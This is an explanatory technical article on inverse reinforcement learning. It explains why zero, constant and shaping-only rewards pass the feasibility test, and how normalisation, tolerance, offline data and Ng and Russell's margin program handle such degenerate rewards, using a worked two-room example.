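# Degenerate reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning and how to choose an informative one

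## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and why do many rewards explain the same behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from how it behaves. The inferred goal is expressed as a reward function, which assigns each state of the world, or each state and action, a number that measures how good it is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The inverse problem starts with the behaviour, typically that of a person doing a job well, and the task is to find reward functions that would make this behaviour the best available. Researchers call the observed agent the expert and, in the basic version of the problem, assume that it acts optimally.

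People use inverse reinforcement learning when a task is easier to show than to specify. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) point out in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that humans are uncomfortable describing their intent and much more at ease demonstrating the behaviour they believe is right.

Behaviour almost never determines a single reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell with the observation that even an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour cannot identify the reward behind it. Watching the same expert in the same surroundings for longer therefore will not identify the reward either. The standard definitions and one example that can be worked by hand show why.

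### The model, and two rooms to try it on

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′|s,a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a starting-state distribution, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward r(s,a). In the inverse problem, everything except the reward is given.

The example has two rooms, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "move", which always work. The agent starts in A, and the discount factor is 0.5. Each step in A gives a reward of x and each step in B gives a reward of y, whatever the agent does there. Both x and y are between −1 and 1. The expert immediately moves to B and stays there. An observer knows all of this except x and y.

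A policy π is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The expert's policy is "move" in A and "stay" in B.

The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count, with a reward t steps ahead given weight γᵗ. A policy's return is the expected weighted sum of its rewards, E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ)]. Multiplying the return by 1 − γ gives the normalised return, which is on the scale of a single step's reward, so a policy that receives a reward of 1 at every step has a normalised return of 1.

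The value function V(s) of a policy is the return from following that policy starting in state s. In room B the expert collects y at every step, so V(B) = y + 0.5y + 0.25y + … = 2y. In room A the expert collects x once and then moves to room B, whose value is discounted by half, so V(A) = x + 0.5 · 2y = x + y.

The Q-function covers deviations. Q(s,a) is the return from taking action a once in state s and following the policy afterwards:

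Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)].

If the expert stayed in A for one step and then continued as usual, the return would be Q(A, stay) = x + 0.5(x + y) = 1.5x + 0.5y. The advantage of an action, Q(s,a) − V(s), is the gain from that one deviation. Staying in A has advantage 0.5(x − y), since V(A) = x + y. Leaving B has the same advantage, since Q(B, move) = y + 0.5(x + y) and V(B) = 2y.

The occupancy measure describes a policy by where it spends its time. For each state and action it is the discounted share of steps on which the policy is in that state and takes that action:

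d(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

These shares add up to one. The expert's share is 0.5 for moving in A (the first step, with weight 1 − γ) and 0.5 for staying in B (all later steps). The normalised return is the sum of each share times its reward, Σ d(s,a) r(s,a), which is (x + y)/2 for the expert.

### Two definitions of the feasible reward set

*Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) defines an inverse problem as a decision process without a reward, paired with an expert's policy. A reward is feasible if the expert's policy is optimal under it, and the feasible reward set contains all such rewards.

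One way to test for optimality is to look at deviations. A reward is feasible exactly when the expert's policy has no positive advantage anywhere: Q(s,a) − V(s) ≤ 0 for every state and action. A positive entry would mark a place where the expert could have done better. On the actions that the expert does take, the advantage must be exactly zero. In the two rooms the test reads 0.5(x − y) ≤ 0, so the feasible set is

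y ≥ x.

The observer can learn only that room B is at least as good as room A, not how much better it is or whether either room is good or bad in absolute terms.

When the reward depends only on the state, as it does here, the test is even simpler. The immediate reward is the same for every action, so it cancels out, and the expert's action must only lead to next states with an expected value at least as high as any other action would give. The lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Oh, derives the condition this way. For the rooms, it means 2y ≥ x + y, which is y ≥ x again.

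The other definition goes through occupancy measures. Not every set of shares is possible: the discounted time an agent spends in a state has to equal the time it starts there plus the time that flows in from elsewhere. Written out, for every state s,

Σₐ d(s,a) = (1 − γ) μ₀(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) d(s′,a′),

where μ₀ is the starting distribution and the last sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. The occupancy measures that satisfy these equations form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Finding an optimal policy then amounts to a linear program, that is, maximising the linear expression Σ d(s,a) r(s,a) over the polytope. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, define the feasible set from here, as all rewards between −1 and 1 for which the expert's occupancy measure is a maximiser.

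Room A allows only three distinct deterministic behaviours, so the program is easy to solve by inspection.

| Behaviour from room A | Occupancy measure | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|
| Move to B, then stay (the expert) | ½ on moving in A, ½ on staying in B | (x + y)/2 |
| Stay in A | 1 on staying in A | x |
| Go back and forth | ⅔ on moving in A, ⅓ on moving in B | (2x + y)/3 |

The expert beats staying in A by (y − x)/2 and beats going back and forth by (y − x)/6. Both differences are non-negative exactly when y ≥ x, so the two definitions agree.

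The two definitions do not always agree. For example, an expert that always stays in its current room never reaches B if it starts in A. Its occupancy measure is then optimal whenever x ≥ y. But the advantage test also requires staying to be optimal in B, which is true only if y ≥ x, so only rewards with x = y pass. The two definitions coincide when the expert reaches every state with positive probability, as the expert in the running example does.

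Papers also differ in the range of rewards they allow. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant changes no optimal policy, so a difference in return can only be called large or small once the rewards are bounded. Kim, Zhang and colleagues use the interval from −1 to 1. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) uses 0 to 1. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to one. Any rule that picks the reward from the set that maximizes some quantity will depend on this choice.

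This all assumes that the expert maximises expected return. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) gives a case where that assumption fails. A ship's captain values three ports at 10, 5 and 1, and sailing into shark-infested water at −100. The best route leads to the first port but runs close to the sharks. The captain, who tends to make mistakes when tired, takes a safer route to the second port instead. This behaviour is not optimal under the captain's true reward, so the true reward lies outside the feasible set, and observing more of the captain's behaviour will not change that.

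### What a feasible reward is made of

The definitions so far provide a test for a given reward. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues also prove a formula that generates every reward that passes. A reward is feasible if and only if it has the form

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] − g(s,a),

where V is any function of the state, and g is at least zero everywhere and exactly zero on the actions the expert takes. Here g(s,a) is the action gap: how much is lost by taking action a once and then going back to following the expert. It is the advantage with its sign flipped. The rest, V(s) − γ E[V(s′)], is the value part, and V turns out to be the expert's own value function under the reward in question.

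The formula follows from the linear program's dual. Every linear program has a companion program called its dual, and a candidate solution is optimal when the dual has a matching solution. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues show that the expert's occupancy measure is therefore optimal when some function V meets two conditions. First, V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] must be at least r(s,a) for every state and action. Call the difference g(s,a). Second, the average of V over the starting states, times 1 − γ, must equal the expert's normalised return. By the flow equations, this second condition holds exactly when g, weighted by the expert's occupancy measure, sums to zero. Since no term in that sum is negative, each must be zero, so g is zero for every state and action the expert visits. Rearranging the definition of g then gives the formula.

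The two components do very different work. Follow any path through the states and add up V(sₜ) − γV(sₜ₊₁) with the weights γᵗ. Each term cancels against the next, and only V at the starting state survives. The value part therefore contributes the same amount to the return of every policy, good or bad, and leaves their ranking untouched. (Reinforcement learning practitioners know this trick as reward shaping.) What separates the expert from another policy π is the action gap alone:

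normalised return of the expert − normalised return of π = Σ d(s,a) g(s,a),

with d the occupancy measure of π. In words, a policy falls behind the expert by the gaps of the actions it takes, in proportion to how often it takes them. The rooms bear this out. The action gap is 0.5(y − x) in both. An agent that stays in A incurs it all the time and loses (y − x)/2. An agent that goes back and forth deviates from the expert only when it leaves B, a third of the time, and loses (y − x)/6.

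Suppose there are S states and N actions, and the expert takes a single action in each state. The function V has S free numbers and the gap has N − 1 per state, for a total of S × N, which is also how many numbers a reward function contains. Knowing the expert's full policy therefore does not remove even one dimension of uncertainty; it only requires the gaps to be non-negative. An expert who mixes several actions in the same state reveals more about the reward, because all of those actions must have a gap of exactly zero.

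The possible reward pairs (x, y) for the two rooms fill a square, and the condition y ≥ x rules out half of it. The remaining triangle includes the point x = −1, y = 1, where the expert has a strong reason to move, and the edge x = y, where the expert has no reason to move. The reward of zero in both rooms lies on that edge.

In the example, a reward with four separate numbers, one for each room and action, would let an observer choose V and g independently. If the reward depends only on the room, both gaps must equal 0.5(V(B) − V(A)), so V determines g. Restricting the form of the reward therefore rules out some rewards before any selection criterion is applied. In the general problem, every selection criterion is a choice of V and g, so the formula makes it possible to compare criteria that their inventors describe in different terms.

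### Why not just copy the expert?

Behavioural cloning trains a learner to copy an expert's behaviour without inferring the reward behind it. This may be enough if the learner will face the same environment as the expert. Metelli (2024), in *Recent Advancements in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons to infer the reward. The reward helps people interpret the expert's decisions, and it can carry over to an environment where the expert's policy would no longer make sense.

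Suppose room A is worth x = 0 and room B is worth y = 1, and in a second building the two actions have swapped effects, so "stay" takes the agent through the door and "move" leaves it where it is. A clone chooses "move" in room A, as the expert did, so it remains there forever and its return is zero. A learner that knows the rooms' rewards can make a new plan, choose "stay" and reach B, for a normalised return of 0.5.

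But this works only with the right sort of reward. Suppose the reward gives −1 for staying in A, −1 for moving in B, and 0 for everything else. It is feasible in the first building (with V = 0 and a gap of 1 for both deviations), and the expert's policy is the only optimal one under it. But this reward only restates the expert's policy as penalties, and in the second building it keeps the learner in room A, exactly like the clone.

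Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues argue that seeing an expert take an action shows that the action is optimal, but not how much worse the others would have been. To prove guarantees for transfer, they assume that every reward feasible in the original environment is also feasible in the new one. They consider this assumption unavoidable in their setting, but it is strong, and the second building violates it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method for selecting the environments in which to observe the expert, intended to find a reward that transfers across a whole family of environments. The prospect of transfer is a good reason to want a reward, but a feasible reward will not necessarily transfer.

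### From one reward to the whole set

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. They called the large size of this set "degeneracy" and used heuristics to choose one reward from it, favouring rewards that distinguish the expert's policy from other policies.

For two decades, most researchers likewise used a criterion to pick one reward from the many that explain the expert's behaviour. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues list some of these criteria, including matching the expert's average features, maximum margin planning, maximising entropy, and training a reward against an adversary. The results were hard to compare because two methods could disagree due to differences in the data or merely because they selected rewards by different criteria.

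Their 2021 paper studied the whole set of feasible rewards. They describe an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm as a choice function that takes in a problem and returns one of its feasible rewards. Setting that choice aside let them ask how errors in the observer's knowledge distort the set. For any truly feasible reward, the estimated set contains a reward whose distance from it has a bound with two terms. One term comes from actions that the observer wrongly believes the expert takes, and vanishes once the observer has correctly identified a single expert action in each state. The other comes from the observer's errors about where actions lead.

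The later paper by Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli bounds the number of samples needed to recover the set of rewards that explain the behaviour, for problems that last a fixed number of steps H and an observer who can query any state. In the worst case, any algorithm needs on the order of (H³SN/ε²)(log(1/δ) + S) samples to recover the set to within ε with a probability of failure of at most δ, where S is the number of states and N the number of actions. Sampling every state-action pair equally often achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors.

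The same paper shows that narrowing the choice of rewards can make the estimate unstable. A small error about the environment shifts the full feasible set only a little, but it can cause a large jump in subsets that people commonly use instead. In one example, the reward depends only on the state, and the expert's action leads to the first of two final states with a probability slightly above a half. An estimate slightly below a half reverses which final state must be the better one. However small the error, the estimated set is then at a distance of at least 1 from the true one, with rewards on a scale from −1 to 1. A similar jump occurs when every action that is worse than the expert's must be worse by some fixed minimum.

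Metelli describes the feasible-set approach as postponing the selection of a reward, which seems right, because anyone who wants to train an agent must still give it a single reward. For example, TRAVEL, the algorithm that Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues proposed in 2021, estimates the feasible set and then uses an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning algorithm to choose a reward from it.

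## Why do the zero reward and other flat rewards pass the test?

A reward is feasible when no other policy would have earned more than the expert's, so any reward under which every policy earns the same is feasible. If both rooms are worth zero, every value and Q-value is zero, so no action has a positive advantage and the reward passes the test. The linear program gives the same result because its objective Σ d(s,a) r(s,a) is zero at every point of the polytope, which makes every point a maximiser, including the expert's. This doesn't depend on the rooms, the discount factor or the expert's choices, so the zero reward is feasible in every problem and for every expert. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls it degenerate and of no practical use because it makes every other policy optimal too.

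More data of the same kind will not rule out a flat reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that no single experiment can establish that an agent's reward is not constant, even if it reveals the agent's whole policy. The paper also concludes that an algorithm guaranteed to recognise an agent with a zero reward would be wrong about some other agents. A zero-reward agent may do anything, including moving to B and staying there, so the algorithm would have to return the zero reward for this behaviour even when an agent went to B because B is better. A researcher who rejects the zero reward is therefore assuming that the expert cares about something, since the demonstrations do not show it.

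### Rewards that look informative but are flat

Constant rewards have the same problem as the zero reward. The shares in an occupancy measure add up to one, so a reward of c at every step gives every policy a normalised return of c. In the two rooms, constant rewards are the points with x = y, which form one edge of the triangle of feasible rewards. Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020) call arbitrary constant rewards "degenerate solutions" in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their remedy is to add a strongly convex penalty on the policy to the model of the agent. A constant reward then has only one optimal policy, so it is ruled out if the expert acts differently.

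Constant rewards are easy to spot. Most flat rewards are not, because any reward that is all value part, V(s) − γ E[V(s′)], gives every policy the same return, whatever function V is. Take the two rooms, let the reward depend on the action as well as the room, and set V(A) = 0 and V(B) = 1. With a discount factor of 0.5 this gives:

| | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Room A | 0 | −0.5 |
| Room B | 0.5 | 1 |

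Every policy that starts in A has a return of exactly zero, although the table alone might suggest that the agent dislikes leaving A, enjoys B, and enjoys leaving B even more. Staying in A earns nothing. The expert receives −0.5 for moving and then 0.5 at every step in B, which after discounting is worth 0.5 at the start. An agent that goes back and forth alternates between −0.5 and 1, and each 1 comes one step after a −0.5, so discounting halves it and the two cancel.

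These rewards form a family with one free number, V(s), for each state. The reward is constant when V is the same in every state, and zero when V is zero everywhere. If the reward may depend only on the room, then only the constant rewards remain in the two-room example, because the entries for "stay" and "move" can agree only if V(A) = V(B).

A reward of this kind is flat only in the environment and at the discount factor for which its V cancels out. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that whenever actions affect where the agent goes, there is a reward that differs from zero only by shaping at one discount factor but at another ranks some policies above others. In the table above, for example, raising the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.9 leaves the normalised return of staying in A at 0 but raises the expert's to 0.4 and that of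 going back and forth to about 0.21.

The expert now comes out ahead only because we chose V(B) = 1. With V(B) = −1, every entry in the table changes sign. The new reward is just as flat at a discount factor of 0.5, and therefore just as feasible, but at 0.9 it makes staying in A the best policy. The same happens in the second building, where "stay" and "move" have swapped effects: a planner goes to B under the original table and stays in A for good under its negative. No observation of the expert in the first building favours one table over the other. So a flat reward may be harmless where the observer learned it, if somebody notices that it is flat, but produce definite and arbitrary behaviour elsewhere.

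### Rewards that are flat in places

Some rewards fall between a flat reward and one that singles out the expert, because their gap is zero for some, but not all, of the actions the expert avoids. In the rooms example, a reward of −1 for leaving B and 0 for everything else has V = 0, a gap of 1 for leaving B, and a gap of 0 for staying in A. Going back and forth now lowers an agent's normalised return by a third of a point. But the reward reflects only the expert's choice to stay in B, not its choice to leave A, so an agent that never leaves A earns as much as the expert, as does one that waits in A for ten steps before moving.

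For problems with a fixed number of steps, *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a sufficient condition for avoiding such ties. The expert's policy is the only optimal one if every action the expert does not take has a strictly negative advantage. Kim, Zhang and colleagues use the linear program to warn that when the gap of an unchosen action is zero, a policy can shift some of its time to that action without violating any optimality condition, so the expert's occupancy measure may not be the only optimum.

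Zero gaps do not always create a tie in return from the start. For example, suppose an expert starts in A and stays there, under a reward with a gap of 1 for leaving A and gaps of zero for everything in B. The zero gaps in B create no such tie, because an agent must incur the gap of 1 to get there.

### What a planner does with a tie

A planner looks for a policy with the highest return under a given reward function. If several policies tie, the choice among them depends on something other than the reward, such as the order in which the program lists actions, a random seed or a rounding error.

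Suppose the rooms are really worth x = 0 and y = 1, and an observer gives a planner the feasible reward x = y = 0. The expert's normalised return under the true reward is 0.5. If the planner breaks ties by taking the first action on its list and "stay" comes first, the agent stays in A and its true return is 0. If "move" comes first, the agent goes back and forth and its true return is 1/3. If the planner tosses a coin at every step, the true return is 1/4. All of these policies are optimal under the reward the planner received, so a check that it reached the best achievable return would find nothing wrong.

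The choice of reward can be arbitrary in the same way. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues point out that a linear program that imposes only the feasibility conditions does not rule out degenerate rewards, and that the solver may return one depending on its objective or tie-breaking rule. If that reward is flat, the planner may then choose the behaviour arbitrarily.

### The cone at the expert's corner

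The occupancy polytope shows how all these rewards relate to each other. For the two rooms, it is a triangle. An occupancy measure has four shares, and the two flow equations remove two dimensions, leaving a flat figure. Its corners are the three deterministic behaviours from room A: the expert's, staying in A, and going back and forth. Randomised policies fill in the sides and the interior.

A reward acts as a direction in this picture. The return grows along the direction and the optimal policies are the points that lie furthest along it. The feasible rewards are therefore the directions in which no point of the polytope lies further out than the expert's, that is, all r with

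Σ r(s,a) (dₑ(s,a) − d(s,a)) ≥ 0 for every d in the polytope,

where dₑ is the expert's occupancy measure. Mathematicians call this set the normal cone at dₑ, and Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues describe their feasible set as the part of the normal cone that satisfies their normalisation.

The feasible set is a cone because doubling a feasible reward, or adding two feasible rewards, always gives another feasible reward. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) shows, using costs instead of rewards, that the feasible set is also a closed convex cone when states and actions are continuous.

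The cone's being closed also explains why the zero reward is always feasible. Repeatedly halving any feasible reward gives a sequence of feasible rewards that approaches zero, and a closed set contains the limits of its sequences. Requiring strictly positive gaps would exclude zero, but the set would still contain rewards with gaps of a thousandth or a billionth, which are nearly indistinguishable from zero in a planner with finite precision.

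The two action gaps alone decide which part of the triangle is optimal:

| Gap for staying in A | Gap for leaving B | Optimal part of the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | The expert's corner |
| Zero | Positive | The side from the expert to staying in A |
| Positive | Zero | The side from the expert to going back and forth |
| Zero | Zero | The whole triangle |

Rewards with two positive gaps make up the interior of the cone. Setting either gap to zero moves the reward to the boundary and makes more policies optimal. The flat rewards lie where the two boundaries meet and both gaps are zero.

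Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general. For any feasible reward, the optimal occupancy measures form a face of the polytope (a corner, a side, or a higher-dimensional equivalent) that contains the expert. If the reward is in the relative interior of the feasible set, meaning the interior within the dimensions the set spans, this face is the smallest one containing the expert.

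The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a reward r in the relative interior gives some policy outside the expert's smallest face the same return as the expert. Some other feasible reward r̄ makes that policy strictly worse than the expert. Because r is in the relative interior, a small enough step from r directly away from r̄ stays inside the cone of feasible rewards. But the reward reached by this step gives the other policy a higher return than the expert, so it is not feasible, which is a contradiction.

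Any reward in the relative interior of the cone therefore has as few ties as possible. Being in the interior is a useful minimum requirement, but it does not set how far inside the reward should be, and a reward just inside the boundary is nearly as flat as one on it.

### Ties that no choice of reward removes

The smallest face that contains the expert can be larger than a single point. An expert who tosses a coin in A, staying on heads and moving on tails, lies partway along a side of the triangle. Both actions must then have a gap of zero, so every feasible reward makes the whole side optimal, including the policies that move at once and never move. If the expert is optimal, this tie is correct because the expert is indifferent between the two actions.

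Other ties come from restrictions on the reward. Suppose room A has a third action, "run", that leads to B exactly as "move" does. If the reward depends only on the room, running and moving have the same Q-value under every such reward, so no criterion can separate them. A reward that also depends on the action could penalise running, but the only reason to do so would be that the expert was never seen to run. If only the rooms matter, the tie is harmless, since either action gets the agent to B.

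In the extreme case, no state is controllable, meaning that the agent's actions never affect where it goes next. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that every policy then has the same value function under any reward that depends only on states. Every such reward is therefore flat, even if it differs greatly between states.

Restricting the reward to one number per room can also leave only flat rewards feasible, even when the expert's actions have effects. If the expert moves back and forth between the rooms forever, leaving A is optimal only if y ≥ x, and leaving B only if x ≥ y, so x must equal y. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes this kind of problem geometrically. Each unchosen action in each state gives a vector whose product with the reward is proportional to the action's gap, and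 a reward is feasible when all these vectors lie on one side of a plane through the origin, or on the plane. For the original expert, who moves to B and stays, both vectors point the same way, and many planes leave them strictly on one side. For the expert who moves back and forth, the vectors point in opposite directions, and the only plane that works passes through both.

The paper lists a regime in which no non-zero reward makes the expert optimal. Taken literally, this is impossible, because constant rewards always pass the test. In practice, the regime consists of cases where only constant rewards pass, as with the expert who goes back and forth. A better selection rule doesn't help in these cases. The observer has to either allow rewards that depend on actions (perhaps the expert enjoys walking through the door) or drop the assumption that the expert is optimal.

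Contradictory evidence from several people can have a similar effect. Kim, Zhang and colleagues consider data in which human evaluators compare two trajectories and pick the better one. If two evaluators disagree, any reward that ranks one trajectory above the other contradicts one of them, and a method that minimises the error may return r = 0. They avoid this by allowing some error in each comparison instead of minimising it.

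### Normalising removes zero but not flatness

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues normalise rewards to be non-negative and add up to one, which excludes the zero reward. They acknowledge that this is not enough, because a reward that is equal for every state-action pair still satisfies the rule. In the two-room example, which has four pairs, that reward is 0.25 everywhere, so every policy has a normalised return of 0.25.

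The rule removes hardly any flat rewards. Adding the same constant to every entry or dividing every entry by the same positive number doesn't change how policies rank, so any reward can be made non-negative by adding a large enough constant and then divided by its total. The disguised flat reward from the earlier table, with entries 0, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, becomes 1/6, 0, 1/3 and 1/2. It is non-negative, adds up to one and is far from constant, but every policy that starts in A has a normalised return of exactly 1/6.

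Other simple rules have similar flaws. Limiting rewards to the interval from −1 to 1 still allows the zero reward. Requiring the entries to add up to zero and to have a fixed overall size excludes every constant, but it allows rewards that consist entirely of the value part. To target flatness directly, a rule has to constrain the gaps, for example by fixing V at zero and requiring the gaps to add up to one. This excludes all the completely flat rewards, but it still allows a single action to have a gap of one while every other unchosen action has a gap of zero. It also excludes every reward in which B is worth more than A whatever the agent does there. The remaining rewards only penalize departures from the expert's policy, and those penalties keep the planner in A in the second building.

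Normalisation fixes the scale for differences in return, and a flat reward has no such differences to begin with.

### Tolerance lets in rewards that point the wrong way

Experts make mistakes and observers have limited data, so practical methods often accept a reward if the expert comes close to optimal under it. They usually measure this by suboptimality, the best achievable return minus the expert's, and require it to be at most some tolerance ε. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues build their feasible sets this way for demonstrators known to be imperfect, and the linear program of Kim, Zhang and colleagues also has a tolerance.

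Suboptimality is measured in units of reward, so multiplying a reward by 0.05 also multiplies the expert's suboptimality by 0.05, although the ranking of policies does not change. For example, the reward x = 1, y = −1 makes A as good and B as bad as the limits allow. The best policy is to stay in A, which has a normalised return of 1. The expert's return is 0, so its suboptimality is 1 and the reward fails any reasonable test. If the reward is scaled down to x = 0.05, y = −0.05, staying in A earns 0.05 and the expert still earns 0, so the suboptimality is 0.05. This reward passes with a tolerance of 0.1, even though no policy does worse under it than the expert's. Staying in A is the only optimal policy, so a planner given this reward will do the opposite of what the expert did.

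In the rooms example, the expert's suboptimality is (x − y)/2 whenever A is worth more than B, so a tolerance of 0.1 admits every reward with x − y up to 0.2. On the square of possible rewards, this adds a band beside the feasible triangle that contains about 16% of the rewards that pass. The zero reward lies on the boundary of the feasible set under the exact test, but any positive tolerance puts it in the interior, so sufficiently small rewards in every direction also pass.

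Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues know that the tolerance depends on the scale of the reward, and they chose their normalisation partly to fix that scale. But fixing the scale does not rule out the small wrong-way rewards, because adding a constant to them can make them satisfy the normalisation. For example, suppose both actions in A are worth 0.3 and both actions in B are worth 0.2. The four entries add up to one, the expert's suboptimality is again 0.05, and the best policy is again to stay in A.

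Large problems make this worse. With non-negative rewards, no policy's suboptimality can exceed the largest entry of the reward, and when the entries must add up to one, they tend to be small. A 20-by-20 grid with 5 actions has 2,000 state-action pairs, so the average entry is 0.0005. If a reward is spread evenly over any ten or more pairs, no entry exceeds 0.1, so every policy passes with a tolerance of 0.1. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues use these sizes and this tolerance in their grid-world experiment, but they apply a further criterion to choose a reward from the feasible set.

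Dividing the suboptimality by the difference between the best and worst policies' returns would make the measure independent of scale. The shrunken wrong-way reward would then score 1, the worst possible value, just as the full-sized one does. For a flat reward, the ratio is zero divided by zero, so the test would need a separate rule for that case.

### Incomplete data

So far the observer has known where every action leads and what the expert would do in every room, but recorded data are usually less complete. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) study an observer who has a set of recordings and cannot ask for more. Some recordings show the expert, who always takes the same action in a given state at a given step. Others may show a second policy, called the behavioural policy, which at least sometimes takes the expert's actions and may also take others. The problem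 lasts a fixed number of steps, and the reward may differ from one step to the next.

Even unlimited recordings of this kind don't show where an action leads if nobody in the data tried it, or what the expert would do in states it never visits. A cautious observer could keep only a conservative set of rewards, those that are feasible whatever the missing facts turn out to be.

Lazzati and colleagues prove that this caution can leave only "almost-constant" rewards in the conservative set if feasibility requires the expert's policy to be optimal in every state. This happens when the behavioural policy fails to reach at least one state at every step, a condition that is easy to satisfy in practice. At each step after the first, almost-constant rewards assign the same number to every action in the states missing from the data and to the expert's action in the states it visits. The other actions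 in the visited states can have lower rewards, but not higher ones. At the first step, each starting state can have its own number.

The proof begins in a state that the data do not cover. The expert might do anything there, so every action must be optimal. Nobody knows where these actions lead, so the reward must make them equally good whatever the next states are. If two actions lead to the same next state, they can be equally good only if their immediate rewards are equal. If they lead to different states, those states must then have equal values. Since these could be any two states, all states at the next step must have the same value, and from then on no state is better than any other. The expert's action in a visited state must therefore earn the same immediate reward as an action in an uncovered state, and any other action in the visited state can earn at most that.

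The two-room example meets the condition. Suppose the problem lasts three steps, without discounting, and the expert's recordings are the only data. The expert is in A at the first step and in B at the second and third, so the data lack B at step one and A at steps two and three. If the reward depends only on the room, the theorem implies that A and B have the same value at steps two and three. The true reward x = 0, y = 1 is feasible, but the conservative set excludes it.

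These almost-constant rewards are not always flat. In the states the expert visits, one of them gives 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others, which makes the expert strictly better than any policy that deviates there. But these rewards cannot express that one state is better than another, which is the part of a reward an observer would want to take to a new environment.

Lazzati and colleagues avoid the theorem's conclusion by changing the definition so that only the return from the starting states counts, as in the definition through occupancy measures. They show that a reward then passes exactly when the expert's actions are optimal in the states the expert visits. The expert's unknown choices in unvisited states no longer matter, so the step of the proof that made every action optimal there fails. To handle the remaining unknown, the effects of actions, they define an inner set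 of rewards that are feasible under every set of effects consistent with the data, and an outer set of rewards that are feasible under at least one. The true feasible set lies between them, and the researchers prove that no tighter pair can be learned from the same data.

In the three-step example, the change restores x = 0, y = 1. The expert earns 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, and no policy that starts in A can earn more, wherever the untried actions lead. But the new definition does not remove any flat rewards. The zero reward is feasible whatever the missing facts are, so it always belongs to the inner set. The same paper's PIRLO algorithm sorts candidate rewards into surely feasible, surely infeasible and undecided, and will therefore classify the zero reward as surely feasible.

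Even under the new definition, having recordings of only the expert restricts the rewards further. Lazzati and colleagues prove that in every reward of the inner set, the expert's action has an immediate reward at least as high as that of any other action in the same state. The recordings don't show where an untried action leads, so it might lead to the same place as the expert's action, and it would then be the better choice if its immediate reward were higher. This excludes every reward under which the expert gives up some immediate reward to gain more later. Lazzati and colleagues remark that this brings inverse reinforcement learning closer to behavioural cloning, with the same limitations.

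Suppose the reward is −0.2 for walking through the door from A, 0 for staying in A, and 1 for each step in B. The expert's return over three steps is −0.2 + 1 + 1 = 1.8. If "stay" also led from A to B, an agent could have had a return of 2, so the inner set excludes this reward even if it is the true one. Lazzati and colleagues also show how to lift this restriction. If the observer knows where an unchosen action leads, and it leads somewhere other than the expert's action does, the inner set contains rewards that give the unchosen action a higher immediate reward. In this example, one recording of an agent that chose "stay" at the first step and was still in A at the second would be enough to return the true reward to the inner set.

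## Which reward favours the expert by the largest margin?

A reward in the interior of the feasible set leaves as few ties as possible, but it may lie so close to the boundary that the expert is barely ahead of the alternatives. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell looked for the reward that puts the expert furthest ahead, and several later methods build on the same idea.

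### Ng and Russell's program

Their criterion measures the expert's lead one action at a time. In each state, it takes the expert's advantage over the next-best action, and it adds these up over all states:

maximise Σₛ minₐ [Q(s,a\*) − Q(s,a)] − λ Σₛ |r(s)|

subject to Q(s,a\*) − Q(s,a) ≥ 0 for every state s and action a, and |r(s)| ≤ R for every s.

Here a\* is the expert's action in state s, the minimum runs over the other actions, and the reward depends only on the state. The first constraint is the feasibility test. The user chooses the constants R and λ.

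This problem can be written as a linear program, even though it contains a minimum and an absolute value. With the expert's policy fixed, every Q-value is a weighted sum of rewards with known weights, so each gap is linear in r. In each state s, a variable tₛ that may not exceed any of the state's gaps can replace the minimum, because maximising the sum of the tₛ raises each one to the smallest gap. A second set of variables replaces |r(s)| in a similar way.

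The objective needs the bound R because doubling a reward doubles its score, so without a bound there is no maximum whenever some reward scores above zero. For the same reason, changing R from 1 to 100 only changes the scale of the answer.

The penalty favours simple rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that it encourages a reward that is non-zero in only a few states.

### When the penalty brings back the zero reward

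Both gaps in the two rooms are 0.5(y − x), so the objective is

(y − x) − λ(|x| + |y|).

When λ is below 1, adding reward to B or taking it from A raises the margin more than it raises the penalty, so the answer is x = −1, y = 1. When λ is above 1, the penalty rises more, and the answer is x = y = 0. When λ is exactly 1, every pair with x ≤ 0 ≤ y scores zero, and the solver may return any of them. The penalty can therefore bring back the all-zero reward that the objective was meant to exclude, and the answer jumps to it as λ passes 1 rather than shrinking gradually.

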